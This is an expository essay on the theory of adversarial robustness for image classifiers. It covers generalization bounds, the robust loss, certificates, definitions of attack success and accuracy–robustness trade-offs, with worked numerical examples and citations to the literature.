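# Can generalization bounds be used to analyse the expected adversarial robustness of neural networks?

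## Generalization bounds, adversarial examples and the argument that joins them

A generalization bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a trained system can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds apply to inputs drawn at random, but inputs to a neural network can also be altered deliberately. Changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice can often make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. A network's expected adversarial robustness is the share of new inputs on which it stays correct under the worst such change. Since about 2018, theorists have tried to bound this share with the inequalities they already had for ordinary error.

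### One fixed classifier

The theory assumes an unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, such as a photograph and the name of what it shows. The learner has only a sample of n pairs, which the theory assumes are drawn from D independently of one another. Successive frames of one video would badly violate this assumption. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong a classifier f is on one pair, on a scale from 0 to some fixed maximum B. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

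The risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a new pair from D. With the 0-1 loss, it is the error rate. The empirical risk R̂(f) is the average loss over the n pairs in the sample. We want to know the risk but can compute only the empirical risk, so the theory is about the difference between them.

Suppose somebody fixes f before drawing the sample. Then the errors of f on the n pairs behave like n tosses of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(f), and R̂(f) is the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how far such a frequency strays from its mean:

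P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The proof uses Markov's inequality. For any s > 0, the chance that the frequency exceeds its mean by at least t is at most exp(−snt) times the expectation of exp(s × the summed deviations). The tosses are independent, so this expectation is a product of n factors, each at most exp(s²/8) because each toss lies between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4t gives the bound exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for deviations below the mean, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

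Now set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the added term is about 0.016. A classifier that errs on 5% of the sample therefore has a true error rate below 6.7%, unless the sample is misleading, which happens at most 1% of the time. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network or the shape of D.

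### A classifier chosen from the data

Hoeffding's inequality requires f to be chosen independently of the sample, but training uses the sample to choose f. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training pair and answers "cat" to every other input. Its empirical risk is zero, but its risk may be very high. The inequality does not apply to the table, because the table depends on the sample.

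The standard repair is to demand a guarantee for every classifier that training might have picked. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the simplest version. Let the class F contain finitely many classifiers. Each has its own set of unlucky samples, with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²), and the probability of hitting any of these sets is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Solving for t as before, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

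R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ( ln(2|F|) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) )

The inequality holds for all members of F at once, so it holds for whichever one training returns. The term ln|F| makes the bound looser than it would be for a single member fixed in advance.

For neural networks, even the logarithm of the class size is large. Any network stored in a computer belongs to a finite class, so the possible networks can be counted. A million parameters at 32 bits each allow 2 to the power of 32 million networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the added term comes to about 14.9, so the theorem guarantees an error rate below roughly 1,490%. A bound that permits an error rate of 100% or more is called vacuous, because it is true but carries no information. With the same 50,000 examples, this bound falls below 100% only for networks with fewer than about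 4,500 parameters.

Counting networks is crude, because many of them behave identically on the data, and theorists have found finer measures. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a standard theorem built on one of them. Attach a random plus or minus sign to each training example, then ask how strongly the losses of the best-matching classifier in F correlate with the signs. The average answer is the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses. For the 0-1 loss the theorem reads, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all f in F,

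R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 × (Rademacher complexity) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

This bound can be vacuous too. Zhao recounts experiments in which Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks on real inputs with random labels, and the networks fitted those labels almost perfectly. If a class can fit any labels, then for every pattern of signs it contains a classifier that errs exactly where the sign is plus, which is on about half of the examples. The complexity is then about 1/2, and doubling it gives about 100%. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes bounds based on the capacity of the class as typically vacuous for modern networks with more parameters than data.

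So the general form of a generalization bound, up to small variations, is

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + C(n, δ, …)

where C is the complexity term and the dots stand for whatever the theorem uses to measure the freedom that training had. That may be the richness of F. It may be the sensitivity of the training algorithm to the replacement of one example, which is the route that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker take, or, in PAC-Bayes bounds, the distance between a learned distribution over networks and one fixed in advance. The statistical problem is the same in each case, and a better C is one that stays small for networks people really train.

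### Adversarial examples and the robust loss

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a correctly labelled input x but that the classifier gets wrong. "Close" means that the distance from x to x′, in a stated norm, is at most a perturbation radius ε. Two common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single coordinate, and ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the change. Zhao cautions that the ball of inputs within ε of x is a model of what the adversary may do and doesn't fully capture which images look alike to people.

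Imperceptible changes to an image can do so much damage because their effects add up over thousands of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take a linear classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and answers "dog" if the total is positive. Let every weight be 0.05 or −0.05. An adversary who may change each number by at most 8/255, about 0.03, moves every number in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers it by less than 0.002, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 4.8. A deep network is roughly linear near a given input, and there the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. Projected gradient descent attacks repeatedly take a small step along the signs of the gradient and pull the result back inside the ball if it has left it.

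To fold the adversary into the theory, one changes the loss. The robust loss at radius ε is the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

ℓ_ε(f, x, y) = the maximum of ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The robust risk is the expected value of ℓ_ε on a new example, R_ε(f) = E[ ℓ_ε(f, x, y) ]. With the 0-1 loss, R_ε(f) is the probability that a new example has at least one misclassified point in the ball around it, and the expected robustness of f is 1 − R_ε(f). Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary risk, and R_ε(f) never decreases as ε grows. Most of the theory uses this definition of robustness, though others average over something else or replace the maximum.

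The order of the two operations matters because the adversary responds to a particular example after it is drawn at random. In the setting of Yin and colleagues, the adversary also knows the trained network completely, but the training sample is clean. The robust risk does not cover poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data.

The robust loss also has a sample average, R̂_ε(f), and the lookup-table problem applies to it too. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) states that the robust loss averaged over the training set cannot by itself be used to assess the robust risk, because the trained predictor can overfit. The difference R_ε(f) − R̂_ε(f) is the robust generalization gap.

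### Attacks from below, certificates from above

Computing the ordinary loss on an example takes one run of the network, but the robust loss is a maximum over infinitely many points, and for a deep network nobody can check them all.

An attack searches the ball around an input for a point with high loss. The loss at any point it finds is at most the maximum over the ball, so it is a lower bound on the robust loss. If the attack fails, the network may be robust at that input or the search may have been poor. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that although the loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary risk, the loss under any particular attack is biased downwards as an estimate of the robust risk, and more test data will not remove the bias.

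They also showed that the bias can be very large. A defence called PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, against the attack its designers used, with changes of up to 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. The same network's accuracy fell below 10% under a stronger attack, which estimates directions from the network's outputs and needs no gradients. On the larger ImageNet collection, the accuracy of a denoising defence fell from 75% to 0% with pixel changes of at most 2 steps, again with no change to the network.

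A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction at a particular input. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), formulates this as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, where the margin is the network's score for the true class minus its score for a rival class. If the smallest margin is positive for every rival, the input is robust. For the linear classifier above, no permitted change can lower the total by more than about 4.8, so a dog photograph that scores 6 has a certificate, and one that scores 3 has an adversarial example if its pixel values leave room for the changes.

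Computing the exact minimum margin for deep networks is infeasible at scale because the problem is NP-complete, so most verification methods compute a provable lower bound on the margin instead. A positive bound proves that the input is robust. A negative bound leaves the input unverified, which, as Li and colleagues stress, can mean either that the input is vulnerable or that the method is too loose to prove it robust. One can still get an upper bound on the robust loss by assigning the maximum loss of 1 to every input that is not certified to be classified correctly.

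Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the network misclassifies 400 under attack (including those it already gets wrong) and the verifier certifies 450 as robust. The average robust loss on these images is then between 40% and 55%, and the gap is due entirely to the remaining 150 images.

### Two things called "certified"

That interval concerns 1,000 particular images. Even if the verifier had settled every one of them, the result would not guarantee anything about new images. Papers use "certified" both for results about particular images and for guarantees that extend to new ones, which causes a good deal of confusion.

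A robustness certificate covers one input and every permitted perturbation of it. A risk certificate is a computed upper bound on the risk or robust risk that holds with stated confidence. It covers the population as a whole and guarantees nothing about any individual input. A network with a risk certificate of 10% could still fail on the next input, and one with a robustness certificate at every training image could be fragile almost everywhere else. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) open *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* by criticizing existing safety certificates for being limited to individual inputs and not capturing generalization to unseen data.

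"Certified" can also describe a guarantee that involves no adversary perturbing test inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker apply formal verification to the training process to prove how far the trained weights could have moved if some training examples had been different. From this they derive a certified bound on the expected gap between ordinary risk and empirical risk.

### The transfer argument

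The idea that joins generalization bounds to robustness is a substitution. Take a generalization bound and write the robust loss wherever the ordinary loss stood:

R_ε(f) ≤ R̂_ε(f) + C_ε(n, δ, …)

Yin and colleagues derive this as an immediate corollary of the theorem quoted above, because the robust loss still lies between 0 and B. A useful statement about the expected robustness of a real network requires more than the corollary. The full transfer argument has four premises.

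1. **The robust loss is an admissible loss.** For a given network it assigns each example one number within a fixed range, and that number depends on no other example in the sample. A theorem that holds for every loss of this kind therefore holds for the robust loss.

2. **The complexity term stays small when the robust loss replaces the ordinary one.** The complexity term measures the freedom of the losses that training could have produced, and the substitution changes those losses even though the networks remain the same. The premise is that C_ε, for networks and samples of realistic size, still leaves the right-hand side well below 100%.

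3. **Someone can compute the robust loss on the sample, or bound it from above.** The right-hand side contains R̂_ε(f), an average of n maxima. The premise is that a feasible calculation gives either its value or a larger number that is close enough to be of use.

4. **The average over independently drawn inputs is the quantity that matters.** Future inputs come from D, independently, as the sample did. The adversary's only power is to move each of them by at most ε, and the person relying on the network wants to know how often it fails, as a share of all inputs.

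These four premises imply that we can use the training data alone to calculate a useful upper bound on the share of new inputs on which the adversary succeeds, and that this bound holds with confidence 1 − δ.

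## What "expected robustness" can mean

The transfer argument concerns the robust risk, which is the share of new inputs on which an adversary with a given perturbation radius succeeds. Papers on adversarial examples also use "robustness" for the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, taken over all inputs or only over those where the adversary succeeds. Readers can easily mistake a theorem about one of these measures for a theorem about another, and two of them can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite order.

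### Distances and failure rates

For a trained classifier f and an input x, let ρ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that f classifies differently. With the linear dog classifier of the previous section, a score of 6 falls to zero when every pixel value moves by 6/(3,072 × 0.05), or about 10/255, so the photograph with that score has ρ(x) ≈ 10/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The photograph that scores 3 has half that distance.

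*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the robustness of a two-class classifier as the expected distance, which is the average of ρ(x) over the data distribution, measured in the ℓ2 norm. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) uses the same definition for any number of classes. Etmann et al. point out that it does not involve the true labels, so one can approximate it even on unlabelled data.

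In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) fix a radius ε and report two numbers. The adversarial frequency is P(ρ(x) ≤ ε), the share of inputs whose prediction changes somewhere within the radius. The adversarial severity is the average of ρ(x) over only those inputs. Despite the name, a small severity is worse than a large one, because it means the adversarial examples lie very close to the inputs. Bastani and colleagues consider the frequency more important in most cases and use the severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

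None of these numbers depends on whether the original answer was right. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, therefore define the astuteness of a classifier at radius r as

P( ρ(x) ≥ r and f(x) = y )

An input counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and gives the same label to every point closer than r. The probability of drawing such an input is 1 − R_r(f), the expected robustness from the previous section, except for how the two definitions treat points at a distance of exactly r.

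Astuteness can fall to zero while accuracy stays high. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri study the classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. Suppose that, whatever the input, the label is 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise. As the training set grows, the accuracy of this classifier tends to 90.5%. But training examples labelled 0 appear closer and closer to every input, and the classifier predicts 0 in the neighbourhood of each one. The distance ρ(x) therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the astuteness at any positive radius.

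The failure rates at all radii together determine the expected distance. For a single input, ρ(x) is the length of the range of radii below ρ(x), so it equals the integral over r of a function that is 1 while r < ρ(x) and 0 from there on. Take the expectation over x and swap it with the integral, which is legitimate because nothing here is negative:

E[ρ(x)] = ∫₀^∞ P( ρ(x) > r ) dr

The expected distance is the area under the curve that plots the share of inputs still robust at radius r against r. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the discrete version for inputs that are strings of bits. Distance is the number of flipped bits, so the area becomes a sum over r = 0, 1, 2 and so on of one minus the adversarial risk at r.

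Very different curves can enclose the same area. For example, every input of classifier A might lie at distance 1 from the decision boundary, while half the inputs of classifier B lie on the boundary and the other half lie at distance 2 from it.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected distance | 1 | 1 |
| Failure rate at radius 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Failure rate at radius 1.5 | 100% | 50% |
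| Severity at radius 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

A is the better choice against an adversary with radius 0.5 but is useless at radius 1.5, even though the two have the same expected distance. A large expected distance also does not imply a low failure rate, because a few very robust inputs can raise the average. If 1% of inputs lie at distance 100 and the rest at 0, the mean is again 1, but the failure rate is 99% at every radius below 100.

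If no distance exceeds a known maximum M, the mean gives a lower bound on the share of robust inputs. Inputs with ρ(x) ≤ r contribute at most r each to the average and the others at most M, so the share of inputs that are robust at radius r is at least (E[ρ(x)] − r)/(M − r). For classifier B at radius 0.5, this bound is one third, while the true share is one half. For real images the bound is very weak. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels can be up to √3072 ≈ 55 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and with M = 55, a mean of 1 and a radius of 0.5, the formula guarantees only that at least 0.9% of inputs are robust.

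The median is more useful here, because a median distance of r means that the adversary changes the prediction on about half of all inputs at radius r. Etmann and colleagues also report medians in their experiments, but because their attacks, particularly the simplest one, produced outliers that would have distorted the mean.

### What counts as a failure

Let c(x) be the true label of x, and let x′ be a perturbed version of x. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature, which differ in what they compare the answer f(x′) with:

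- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x), a different answer from before.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x), a different answer from the true label of the *original* input.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′), a different answer from the true label of the *perturbed* input.

These definitions give different failure rates for a constant classifier. Suppose that half of all photographs show dogs and half show cats, and the classifier answers "dog" to everything. Its prediction never changes, so under the prediction-change definition its failure rate is 0% at every radius and its expected distance is infinite. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri remark that only constant classifiers have a guaranteed distance to the nearest change at every possible input. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the same classifier fails on all the cats and none of the dogs, so its failure rate is 50% at every radius. Under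 the error-region definition, it fails on the cats and also on any dog photograph that a permitted perturbation can turn into a genuine picture of a cat, so its failure rate starts at 50% and can rise towards 100% as the radius grows.

The order reverses for a classifier that makes no errors. Its error-region risk is zero, because no perturbed input can be misclassified, but its risk under the other two definitions can be positive. If a dog photograph lies within ε of a real cat photograph, the perfect classifier correctly changes its answer between them, which both of those definitions count as a successful attack. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason.

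They also show that the choice of definition matters for a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S. The inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the true rule is that certain bits must all be 1. FIND-S starts with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1 and drops a bit from the rule whenever it sees a positive example in which that bit is 0. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one string in a million is positive, so a sample of some 7,000 strings will probably contain no positive example and the algorithm will keep its initial rule. That rule labels almost every string "no" and is wrong on about one in a million. Under the prediction-change definition, the expected distance is about 50 flips, since all the zeros must become ones. Under the error-region definition, it is only about 10, because setting the 20 relevant bits to 1 produces a string whose true label is "yes" but which the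 learned rule still labels "no".

The definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original input and the perturbation cannot change the true label. Without either assumption, prediction change and corrupted instance are still tied together. If f(x′) differs from f(x), at least one of the two answers differs from the true label of x, and both points lie in the ball. Conversely, if some answer in the ball differs from that label, either f was already wrong at x or its prediction changes within the ball. Hence

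P(prediction change) ≤ R_ε(f) ≤ R(f) + P(prediction change)

where R_ε(f) is the robust risk under the 0-1 loss, which follows the corrupted-instance definition. A network with an ordinary error rate of 5% and a prediction-change rate of 20% therefore has a robust risk between 20% and 25%. For accurate networks, a bound on either quantity is nearly a bound on the other.

A practical drawback of the error-region definition is that nobody has labels for the perturbed points. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth give this as a reason to work with corrupted instances. The error-region loss would satisfy premise 1 of the transfer argument if the true labelling is a fixed function, but it fails at premise 3, because computing its average on the sample requires the true label of every point in every ball. The two definitions agree at small radii, where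 perturbations do not change what an image shows. At large radii, a corrupted-instance bound counts some answers as errors that a person would call correct.

### A random network and the order of moves

Some bounds, including PAC-Bayes bounds, apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q over networks. The failure rate is then an average over both the draw and the inputs, and it depends on whether the adversary chooses its attack before or after the draw.

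Suppose one of three networks is drawn, each with probability 1/3, to classify a single input. Each network misclassifies the input under exactly one perturbation within the radius, and that perturbation is different for each network. An adversary who sees which network was drawn can pick the matching perturbation and always succeed. An adversary who must choose a perturbation before the draw succeeds only a third of the time. No adversary can fool the majority vote of the three networks, because at least two of them are right under every perturbation within the radius.

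In symbols, for one example (x, y) with δ ranging over the permitted perturbations, the two random-draw losses are

- adversary after the draw: E_f [ max_δ ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]
- adversary before the draw: max_δ E_f [ ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The "after" loss is always at least as large as the "before" loss. For any network f and any fixed perturbation δ, the loss at δ is at most the largest loss over all perturbations. Averaging over f shows that the average loss at δ is at most the "after" loss. This holds for every δ, including the one that maximizes the average loss, where the average equals the "before" loss. Averaging over examples gives the same inequality for the risks.

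The right order depends on how the owner uses the network. If the owner draws one network and ships it, an adversary may be able to study that network, so the "after" risk applies. If the owner draws a new network for each query and keeps the draw secret, an adversary can know Q but not which network was drawn, so the "before" risk is enough. A guarantee for the "after" order covers both cases.

It also covers the majority vote, with an extra factor of two. If the vote is wrong at some perturbation, networks with at least half of the total probability are wrong there, so the average loss at that perturbation is at least 1/2. The robust risk of the vote is therefore at most twice the "before" risk. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves this for an adversary who chooses from a finite set of sampled perturbations. The resulting bound can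 be loose. In the three-network example it is 2/3, although the vote's robust risk is zero.

Viallard and colleagues give a bound for each order of moves. In the first, each network faces its own worst perturbation. The second uses a single perturbation against the whole vote, which takes less computation, and adds a penalty for how much the networks differ in which perturbations fool them. In the three-network example, the single-perturbation loss is 1/3 and the penalty is 2/3, so the total is 1, the same as the "after" loss. The second bound is therefore no tighter than the first in this example, and it is never tighter in general.

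### Is the robust loss an admissible loss?

Premise 1 of the transfer argument holds for the robust loss if we fix its definition before seeing the data and the ordinary loss has an upper limit. The 0-1 loss has such a limit, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and an adversary will push it as high as possible, so we have to cap it first.

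The expected distance has the same problem, since ρ(x) is infinite for a constant classifier. Capping each distance at ε gives a bounded quantity, whose expectation is the area under the robustness curve up to radius ε. Severity is an average over failing inputs only, which makes it a ratio of two expectations, so theorems about the average of a bounded loss do not apply to it directly.

The premise does not cover an adversary who must apply the same perturbation to every image. The risk is then the largest average loss that any single perturbation can cause, which is not an average of separate losses. This adversary moves before the inputs are drawn, so by the argument about the order of moves, this risk is at most the robust risk.

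#### Measurability

An expected value exists only if the loss is measurable. For the 0-1 loss, this means that the set of inputs on which the adversary succeeds must have a well-defined probability. Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions, always have one. Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier labels "dog". The adversary succeeds on a cat photograph if the photograph lies within ε of some point of A, so the vulnerable cat photographs are those in the union of the ε-balls around all points of A. This is a union of uncountably many balls, so it is not guaranteed to be Borel. Pydi and Jog show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that for any ε > 0, there is a Borel set A for which the union is not Borel.

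They fix this by enlarging the family of sets that have a probability. The union of balls around a Borel set is a continuous image of some Borel set. Under any distribution, such an image differs from a Borel set only within a set of probability zero, so only one probability makes sense for it. In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog extend the result to all Lebesgue-measurable regions A, a still larger family.

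An alternative is to count every input whose distance to A is at most ε. These inputs form a closed set, which is Borel, but the set may contain points from which the adversary cannot reach A. For example, if A is the interval (0, 1], the point −ε is at distance ε from A, but a move of ε takes it only to 0, which is outside A. If the inputs in each class have a probability density, such points have probability zero, so both definitions give the same risk.

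For neural networks, measurability is a formality. The scores are continuous functions of the input, so if ties count as errors, the misclassified inputs of each class form a closed set. The points within ε of that set also form a closed set, and closed sets are measurable. Pydi and Jog accept that ignoring measurability may be harmless in applied work, but say that it has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

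#### Losses that depend on the sample

The maximum loss over the ball meets the requirement to fix the loss in advance, even though the worst perturbation of an input depends on the network, which depends on the training sample. The requirement applies only to the rule that turns a network and an example into a number, and taking the maximum over the ball is a fixed rule. The ordinary loss also depends on the network, and the theorems allow for that.

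Choosing the radius after looking at the results breaks the requirement, though mildly. Suppose someone tests one fixed classifier on 10,000 fresh examples at ten radii and reports the radius with the best result. The union bound covers this choice if each radius gets a tenth of the failure probability. At an overall δ of 1%, the term added by Hoeffding's inequality rises from about 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

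A worse violation can occur when the loss found by an attack is used in place of the maximum loss over allowed perturbations. If the attack is a fixed procedure, such as projected gradient descent with a set number of steps, the loss at the point it finds is admissible, so the bound holds, but only for that attack. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned a digit classifier on adversarial examples from one attack algorithm. The network became more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with their own, more accurate one.

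Now suppose that the attack is a neural network trained on the same sample to produce damaging perturbations. The loss on each example then depends, through the attack's weights, on all the other examples, so the losses are no longer independent, as the bound requires. In the extreme case, the attack could leave every training image unchanged and damage all new images. The average attacked loss would then be low on the sample and high on new inputs, and no theorem for a fixed loss would rule this out. Nobody would deliberately train such an attack, but a similar gap can arise when the classifier and the attack train against each other, because the classifier can learn to resist precisely the perturbations that the attack produces on the training images.

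One solution is to train the attack on separate data and then freeze it. Viallard and colleagues do something similar in their experiments. They split the training data in two and use about 7,000 examples to learn a set of decision trees and a preliminary weighting of their votes. They evaluate the bound on the other 5,000 examples, but attack the preliminary vote instead of the final one, so the perturbations do not depend on the weights learned from those examples. This makes the bound valid, but the perturbations were designed against a different vote from the one they would deploy.

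## What a bound on ordinary error says about robustness

The transfer argument replaces the ordinary loss in a generalization bound with the robust loss. This is necessary because a low error rate doesn't in general guarantee a low robust risk. An ordinary bound controls only one of the two parts of the robust risk, and the other part can be anything from zero to nearly 100%. An ordinary bound also bounds the robust risk only if we know how fast the network's outputs can change.

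### The part that ordinary error leaves out

With the 0-1 loss, an adversary can succeed on an example (x, y) in two ways. Either the classifier is already wrong at x, or it is right at x and wrong somewhere else in the ball of radius ε. No example falls under both descriptions, so the probabilities add up:

R_ε(f) = R(f) + P( f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x )

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the last term the boundary error, because the inputs it counts lie close to the decision boundary. A generalization bound for the ordinary loss limits R(f) but not the boundary error, so a network with a guaranteed error rate of at most 6.7% could have a robust risk of 5% or 100%.

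Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which ordinary error is low but robust risk is high. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is cut into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors. But every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's robust risk is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error rate and robust risk of 50%.

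Their training method, TRADES, minimizes a smooth stand-in for the sum of the two terms. The stand-in for the boundary error compares the network's output at x with its output at nearby points. It doesn't use the label, so one could estimate it from unlabelled inputs. They prove their theorems for expected values over the whole distribution and leave finite samples for later work. Extending the theorems to finite samples would need a generalization bound for a term that contains a maximum over the ball, the same problem that the transfer argument addresses.

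### A classifier with 0.13% error and almost no robustness

The stripes are artificial, but high-dimensional data can produce the same effect with a very simple classifier. This example comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the d features of each input are independent normal variables with mean 3y/√d and variance 1. For d = 3,072, the mean differs from zero by only about 0.054, so any single feature is nearly useless for predicting y. The classifier predicts the sign of the sum of all the features.

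For y = +1, the sum has mean d × 3/√d = 3√d and standard deviation √d. It is negative with probability 0.13%, because it would have to fall more than three standard deviations below its mean. If an adversary lowers every feature by 6/√d, or about 0.108, the sum falls by 6√d. Its mean is then three standard deviations below zero, and the classifier is wrong 99.87% of the time. The same happens with the signs reversed for y = −1. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reworks the example as a swap of the two classes' distributions, which turns an accuracy of A into 1 − A.

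The ordinary error rate does not depend on the number of features d, but the per-feature shift needed to make the classifier fail shrinks as d grows, because a shift of t in every feature moves the sum by t√d standard deviations.

Tsipras and colleagues also add one strong feature, which equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate, and small shifts cannot change its predictions. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on these data, any classifier with an error rate of at most δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against the shift above. The factor of 19 is 95% divided by 5%.

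The strong feature and the weak features point to different classes in 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and in 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so every correct answer on such an input under attack is an error on clean data, where such inputs are 19 times rarer. In the other 5% of attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong class, so the classifier can be right only by making errors on the clean inputs where all the features agree.

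A classifier that is 99% accurate therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. More data would not help, because the trade-off is a property of the distribution. For this distribution, a generalization bound that guarantees an error rate below 1% also proves that the robust risk is at least 81%.

One can object that the adversary has changed the evidence. After the shift, the other label is more probable given the features, so a perfectly informed judge would change their answer too. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that this trade-off relies on a different definition of adversarial examples from their own error-region definition.

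We can answer the objection by changing the example slightly so that the strong feature always equals y. Its sign is then the true label, and a shift of 0.108 cannot change it. The classifier that ignores this feature and adds up the weak ones still has an error rate of 0.13%, and under attack its failure rate is 99.87% by all three failure conventions. A classifier that uses the strong feature has an error rate of 0% with or without the attack. A bound on ordinary error could hardly distinguish the two classifiers.

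Ordinary training can choose the fragile classifier. Tsipras and colleagues consider data with a strong feature that is right at most 97.5% of the time and slightly more informative weak features. They prove that a linear support vector machine that minimizes its expected ordinary loss on this data has an ordinary accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. If it minimizes the expected adversarial loss instead, it relies on the strong feature, and its ordinary and robust accuracy both equal that feature's accuracy.

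### Small errors with many neighbours

In these examples, some other classifier would have been more robust. For certain data distributions, any classifier with a small but nonzero error rate must be fragile. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, so that each coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be its probability. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

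P( x lies within distance r of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r )

where distance is Euclidean and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, which is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary then matters, and it is a standard normal variable. A half-space with probability 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so half of all inputs lie within that distance of the half-space. At least half of all inputs lie that close to any other set with probability 1%.

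A typical input in 3,072 dimensions has length √3072 ≈ 55, so a distance of 2.33 is about 4% of its length. Ninety-nine percent of inputs lie within twice that distance of an error. Reducing the error rate helps little. Even at an error rate of one in a million, half of all inputs lie within 4.75 of an error.

This inequality needs a lower bound on the error rate, so a generalization bound, which is an upper bound, cannot be used in it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound for a fixed classifier. If the classifier misclassifies 5% of 10,000 fresh examples, its error rate is at least 3.4% with 99% confidence. For Gaussian data, at least half of all inputs would then lie within a distance of about 1.83 of an error.

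*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the inequality to noisy copies of a single image, which follow a Gaussian distribution. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel value, a 1% error rate on the noisy copies implies a median distance of at most 0.23 from a copy to its nearest error, while the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54. For five image classifiers, projected gradient descent found errors at distances close to the largest that the inequality allows. The true distances may be shorter, since an attack can miss the nearest error. These results do not cover clean photographs, which are not Gaussian copies of one image.

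#### Why the result needs the error-region convention

The inequality applies to a fixed set E. Under the error-region convention, the errors form such a set, because whether f is wrong at a point does not depend on where the adversary started. Under the corrupted-instance convention, the same point can count as an error from one starting point but not from another, so the errors do not form a fixed set.

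The constant classifier from the previous section shows that the inequality can then fail. If 1% of Gaussian inputs are cats and the classifier always outputs "dog", its corrupted-instance failure rate is 1% at every radius, but the inequality would require at least 50% at radius 2.33.

A separate limit applies even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) generalizes a result that relates the lowest achievable robust risk to a transport distance between the classes, which measures how much of one class an adversary can match with the other by small moves. For example, an adversary with radius 3/√d, half of the shift above, can move the mean of every weak feature to zero in both classes. The two classes then have identical distributions over these features, so no classifier that sees only the weak features can have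 a robust risk below 50%. Here a successful attack does make the classifier's answer wrong for the original label.

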